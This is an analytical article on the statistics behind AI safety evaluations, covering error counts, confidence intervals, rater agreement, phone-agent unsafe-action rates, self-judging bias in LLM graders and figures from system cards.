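| Evaluation | Main safety result | What the researchers reported | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing medical information | 6% to 28% over-confident answers, 50 per model | Wilson intervals, equivalence check, kappa and AC1 | Small samples |
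| Social-needs chatbot | 69% positive safety ratings, 98% or more on several other criteria | Rates with Wilson intervals, kappa | Ceiling effects |
| Chronic illness | 0, 2 and 3 major errors in 20 | Counts and percentages | Too few errors |
| Phone agents | 7.9% to 41.5% unsafe actions | Exact rates without intervals | The set of items is fixed |
| Thyroid eye disease | Safety scores mostly 4 out of 5 | Test results, then the full distribution of scores | A reviewer's request |

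The main safety results within a few events of 0% or 100% are the error counts in the chronic-illness study and the lowest rate in the missing-information study, where 3 of 50 answers were over-confident. Most other rates near 0% or 100% in the five studies are for single criteria, subgroups or secondary outcomes.

### Too few errors to test

Xiao and colleagues defined major errors in advance, including blaming a physical symptom on the patient's mind and failing to recommend professional help when the patient needed it. In the first round, ChatGPT made no major errors, Gemini made two and Doubao made three. Xiao and colleagues tested most of their other outcomes statistically, but they only described these counts because there were too few errors for a stable comparison.

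The reason holds because a non-significant result was likely whether or not ChatGPT and Doubao differed. Even the largest gap, ChatGPT's 0 errors in 20 against Doubao's 3 in 20, has a p-value of 0.23 in Fisher's exact test. Doubao would have needed at least five errors for the difference to be significant, and if its true error rate were 15%, it would have had only a 17% chance of making that many.

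Leaving out the p-value avoids a misleading result, but the study still has only 20 scenarios. The abstract gives the error rates as 0%, 10.0% and 15.0%, which readers could easily mistake for a ranking. Xiao and colleagues did not report Wilson intervals for these errors. The intervals are 0% to 16% for ChatGPT, 3% to 30% for Gemini and 5% to 36% for Doubao, so Doubao could be far less safe than ChatGPT or no different from it.

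The study contains more evidence on this than its main text reports. Xiao and colleagues sent every scenario to each chatbot again three days later to check consistency. ChatGPT's error status was the same in both rounds for all 20 scenarios, so it made no major error in 40 responses. Gemini's status changed in two scenarios, which means it made 0, 2 or 4 major errors in the second round. Doubao's also changed in two, so it made 1, 3 or 5. The second-round counts would show whether the order of the chatbots held, since Gemini did worse than Doubao in some of these combinations.

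Low error counts also depend on the scenarios tested. No chatbot gave unsafe advice on medication or treatment in the first round, but Xiao and colleagues had excluded explicit suicidal intent and psychiatric emergencies from the matched depression and anxiety scenarios because they wanted to study everyday support. All 24 responses to mild symptoms were appropriate, compared with 14 of 24 for moderate symptoms, so the error rate might rise quickly with more serious cases.

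### Small samples

Afrasyab avoided testing every pair of models because each model had only 50 to 100 items per condition, and most of the differences were too small to establish with so few items. This argument would also apply to rates around 50%.

This is correct for most pairs of models. According to the original judge, GPT-5.5 gave an over-confident answer in 7 of 50 conversations and Grok 4.3 in 8, and no test could separate them. But Claude Opus 4.8 gave an over-confident answer in 3 conversations and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14. All four models answered the same conversations, so McNemar's exact test applies. Its p-value for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash is between 0.001 and 0.013, however many conversations both models failed. With a Bonferroni correction for six pairs of models, the threshold would be 0.008, so significance would depend on how many they both failed.

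A reader who saw only the general statement about small samples could miss this difference. Afrasyab does report it through resampling, with Opus having the lowest rate in all 5,000 random resamples of the prompts, based on the votes of four judges. This analysis is sensible, though it serves much the same purpose as the test it replaces.

With so few failures, a reviewer could also read them all. The three flagged responses from Opus were a one-word rewrite, a language correction and an empty reply. Afrasyab, a physician, regarded none as a real over-confident answer. Opus's 6% rate may therefore overstate the problem, which no interval or test would have shown.

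### Ceiling effects and what "agreement" means

Maw and colleagues say they reported percent agreement alongside kappa because of ceiling effects. For example, 80 of the 81 ratings of respectful and culturally sensitive language were positive. They call their intervals descriptive, in keeping with an early feasibility study, and ran no significance tests.

However, the published percentages are the pooled share of positive ratings and do not measure how often the raters agreed. On safety, the nurse practitioner approved 15 of the 27 conversations, the social worker 16 and the physician 25. That is 56 of 81 ratings, or the published 69% (misprinted as "0.69%"). Kappa for safety was −0.04, which is possible with these totals only if all three raters agreed on 9 of the 27 conversations. Pairs of raters therefore agreed on an average of 56% of conversations, which is lower than the published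 69%.

Maw and colleagues consider that low kappa values reflect limited agreement beyond chance and are not a statistical artefact. They are right about safety, where the ratings were well away from the ceiling and the raters had different ideas about the chatbot's job. The chatbot was instructed to end the conversation and alert staff if it detected an emergency, but the raters expected it to ask further questions. In the four urgent cases, only 5 of 12 safety ratings were positive. The team responded by renaming the criterion "Recognition of Physical or Mental Health Emergencies", so scores from the next version may not be comparable with these.

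The same explanation does not hold for the respectful language criterion. One negative rating among 81 gives a kappa of −0.01 no matter which rater gave it or in which case, so the value contains no information about how well the raters agree. Kappa is undefined for the bias criterion, where all 81 ratings were positive.

Even when it is called descriptive, the Wilson interval treats the 81 ratings as independent, although they came from three people rating 27 conversations. For safety, the interval is 58% to 78%, but the physician's rate was 93% and the nurse practitioner's was 56%. The raters applied different standards, so an interval around their average describes none of them well. The separate rates for each rater, which Maw and colleagues also published, are more useful.

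### Does a fixed set of items need error bars?

Tang and colleagues report no interval for any agent's rate. They argue that their percentages are exact measurements on a fixed set of items, not estimates from repeated training runs.

This is correct as a description of 684 recorded actions. Claude Opus 4.6 took 54 unsafe actions and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 71, and other possible items would not change those counts. The items are also not a random sample, so it would be hard to say which population an ordinary interval referred to. Tang and colleagues chose 700 of 736 validated cases to get a fixed number with broad coverage, then excluded 16 that their program could not score.

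But an agent may act differently when it sees the same screen again, even without retraining. The paper reports only one run of the main evaluation, so readers can't tell how much the actions vary between runs. If both agents always repeated their actions, the difference between Claude and Gemini would be exactly 2.5 percentage points, but if the actions varied as much as the usual formula allows, the 95% interval for that difference would be −0.6 to +5.6 points. A second run would have helped to show which case is closer to the truth.

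The argument does not work for conclusions about agents in general. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill at ordinary phone tasks does not reliably predict safe choices. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.239 between an agent's score on ordinary tasks and the share of its relevant actions that were safe, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation is computed across only eight agents. If they are treated as a sample of agents in general, the standard method gives a 95% interval of about −0.56 to +0.81, so the true relationship could still be strong. Testing the same agents on more phone screens would not narrow the interval much.

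The weaker claim that a capable agent can be unsafe needs no statistical test, because one example is enough to show it. MobileAgent 3.5 came fourth of eight on ordinary tasks, but only 31.4% of its relevant actions at risky moments were safe.

"Exact" rates also depend on the scoring program, which compared each action with one safe and one unsafe reference action. In 98 cases, an agent asked the user what to do when the safe reference was a specific action, such as a tap. Counting these cases as safe raises Seed 2.0 Pro's safe rate from 59.2% to 64.0%. This 4.8-point change is larger than the margin of error of an ordinary 95% interval, which is about 3.7 points. Two human experts agreed on 86.1% of a sample of 158 actions, with a kappa of 0.78, but the paper does not report how often the program agreed with the experts.

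### An unsafe rate of 0% from an agent that can't act

The phone study also has the clearest example of a 0% rate that would mislead readers if reported alone. AutoGLM 9B took no unsafe actions on 77 deceptive screens, such as pop-ups with a false close button, but it took no safe actions either. Each time, it tapped somewhere irrelevant, left the page or otherwise failed to deal with the decision.

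Tang and colleagues had anticipated this and sorted actions into safe, unsafe and neither:

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |

Counting only unsafe actions would have ranked AutoGLM between Claude and Gemini. A significance test on the unsafe rates would probably have found no difference among the three, and an interval would not have revealed the problem either.

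An experiment with five models on about 200 of the moments supports this reading. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, the average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because models that can't see the screen rarely find the harmful button. The share of actions that were neither safe nor unsafe rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. So an unsafe rate near 0% can result from the system being unable to do the harmful thing, as well as from safe behaviour or easy items. Researchers can detect this only if they count safe actions separately.

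### Evaluations that did run the test

Fei and colleagues had two eye specialists score every answer from 1 to 5 for safety. All five chatbots had a median score of 4. A Friedman test, which compares how several systems rank on the same questions, gave p = 0.905, and all ten pairwise comparisons had an adjusted p-value of 1.000.

An adjusted p-value of 1.000 comes from the Bonferroni correction and doesn't prove that the chatbots are identical. One way to apply the correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of comparisons and report any result above 1 as 1. With ten comparisons, every original p-value of 0.1 or more becomes 1.000.

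The full distribution of scores is much more informative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 or lower for safety on 2 of 35 questions, while ChatGPT-5.2 and Doubao each did so on 7. Newcombe's interval for the difference between 2 and 7 of 35 is −2 to +31 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish a difference, but it also includes very large differences, which a reader could not infer from a p-value of 1.000.

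Comparing the whole range of scores also allows good answers to offset doubtful ones. ChatGPT had more low scores than Gemini but also more scores of 5, so their averages were nearly the same, at 3.94 and 4.03. This is a problem for safety because excellent answers to other patients don't help a patient who receives a dangerous one.

Fei and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the chatbots are equivalent, and they suspect a ceiling effect. Most scores were one point below the maximum, though, with 72% of the 175 scores at 4 and only 13% at 5. The article describes what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean, but not 4, the score most answers received. Separate yes-or-no questions about specific dangers, such as a missing warning to seek urgent care, might distinguish the chatbots better.

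Afrasyab also ran significance tests on the exam questions, to see whether models still answer correctly when the answer options appear in a different order. GPT-5.5 got 94 of 100 questions right in the original order and 98 after shuffling. Four questions went from wrong to right, and none went the other way. McNemar's exact test gave p = 0.125, but the published bootstrap interval for the gain was 1 to 8 points, which excludes zero, and Afrasyab concluded that shuffling had helped.

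The bootstrap interval is too narrow because there are only four discordant pairs. A resample shows no gain only if it omits all four, which happens 1.7% of the time (0.96^100). A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so it excludes zero. Newcombe's method for paired data gives an interval of −0.7 to +10.0 points. In a larger run with 300 questions, the gain shrank to 0.7 points, which suggests that most of the original four-point gain was chance.

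For the other three models, Afrasyab found that any effect of shuffling was within 5 points in either direction. This result is secure for two of the models but borderline for Grok 4.3, where Newcombe's 90% interval reaches almost exactly 5 points. Accuracy was between 92% and 96%, so it could have improved by at most 4 to 8 points.

### How the judge changed apparent safety

The main finding of the missing-information study is about the judges. Afrasyab originally planned to use GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, as the only judge. Three models from other companies later judged the same responses. The table compares the rates of over-confident answers.

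| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Average of the three judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself and third when the others judged it, and the others gave it a rate more than twice as high. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After Afrasyab adjusted for this leniency, GPT-5.5 still had an advantage of about 10 points when it judged itself, but the interval included zero.

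Across all four models, the tendency of judges to favour a model from their own company had a p-value of 0.04 (1/24). The test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, and the real one was the most extreme, so this is the lowest p-value the test can give. With only one judge and one model from each company, the test could not have provided strong evidence. It also can't distinguish a preference for the company from a preference for a familiar style.

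The judges could all agree and still be wrong. In a subsample of 50 responses, all four judges approved 31, but the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted only 74% of those. A unanimous panel could therefore give a safety rate of 100% even if a careful doctor would reject many of the answers.

The judges also agreed more often when the task was clear. They were unanimous on 88% of responses to prompts that lacked essential information, and on 65% of responses to shortened prompts that were still answerable. The difference may have several causes, but better prompts would probably have improved agreement more than adding judges would.

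Afrasyab reported AC1 beside kappa because most labels were "appropriate", which can lower kappa. The two independent clinicians disagreed about 13 of 50 responses. Their kappa was 0.47 and their AC1 was 0.50, so skewed labels explain little of the low agreement. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have followed two defensible policies, either to ask for the missing facts first or to give conditional advice straight away.

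### System cards

Some of the best-known rates near 100% come from the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. To assess such a rate, readers need to know its value, the number of responses behind it, its interval and how that was calculated, and who or what judged the responses. Kaur's review found that developers rarely publish the exact counts.

A "±" figure can't replace the counts. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reported harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests, ±0.29 percentage points. If 0.29 is one standard error, it corresponds to about 1,460 independent responses, 18 of them harmful. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 5,600 independent responses, 69 of them harmful. Repeated or similar prompts would change these estimates.

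A rounded rate sometimes implies a minimum sample size. On one OpenAI test, GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 99.8% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. If each score is the share of responses that passed, 99.8% requires at least 400 responses, because one failure among fewer would give 99.7% or less. With 400 responses per model, the scores correspond to 1 and about 15 failures, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.001. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the responses are independent and OpenAI used the same test and judge for both models.

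This method fails when two scores are both close to 100%. Scores of 99.8% and 99.9% differ by one safe response if each is based on 1,000 responses, but by 100 if each is based on 100,000, so readers need the counts to know how large the difference is.

The choice of judge matters most when a developer uses one of its own models to grade another. GPT-5.5's rate of over-confident answers more than doubled when other companies' models judged the answers, and a far smaller shift would reverse the order of two systems that both score above 99%. A second judge from another company would make such a rate much easier to trust.

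### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Researchers usually learn only after an evaluation that it produced "too few errors" or "ceiling effects". Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Maw and colleagues report setting a rule in advance for when to omit a significance test. Without such a rule, a developer could report selectively, running a test when its rival has six failures and its own system has none, but calling the same numbers "descriptive" when they are reversed.

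Researchers can prevent this without predicting the results. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of failures as given, so they may look at the total for two systems and decide whether a test is worthwhile, as long as they don't yet know which system each failure came from. For McNemar's exact test, they may do the same with the number of discordant pairs, as long as they don't yet know which system failed in each pair. A colleague can count the failures before anyone adds the names of the systems.

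Researchers have more freedom in choosing the cut-off between safe and unsafe than in choosing the statistical test. The next table shows how many of 35 answers would count as failures under three possible rules, based on the safety scores from the thyroid study.

| Score that counts as a failure | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Doubao | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
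| 3 or lower | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 or lower | 32 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 29 |

Gemini has the fewest failures under the middle rule and the most under the strictest one. Fei and colleagues say they used the middle rule only because a reviewer asked for such a summary. They also printed every score, so readers can apply another rule. Xiao and colleagues did better by setting their threshold for an appropriate response before testing any chatbot.

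Afrasyab gives the fullest account of which methods were planned from the start and which were added later. The original plan included the Wilson intervals, GPT-5.5 as the only judge and a blinded check by human raters. The equivalence check, AC1 and the panel of four judges were added in response to review. Afrasyab does not list the decision not to test every pair in either group.

The late additions improved this study. Under the original plan, GPT-5.5 would have graded its own answers and come second. Committing to an analysis in advance prevents researchers from picking the result they like best, but the plan can still be poor. Changes are acceptable if the researchers label them and also publish the results of the original plan, as Afrasyab did.

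A small adjustment in the phone study shows why results are necessary both with and without the adjustment. On ordinary tasks, Tang and colleagues allowed Claude's taps to land further from the target than those of the other seven agents, because Claude's coordinates were consistently off. They disclosed the adjustment and did not apply it to the safety results. But they calculated the correlation of 0.239 from only eight agents' scores, including Claude's adjusted score, and did not publish the correlation without the adjustment.
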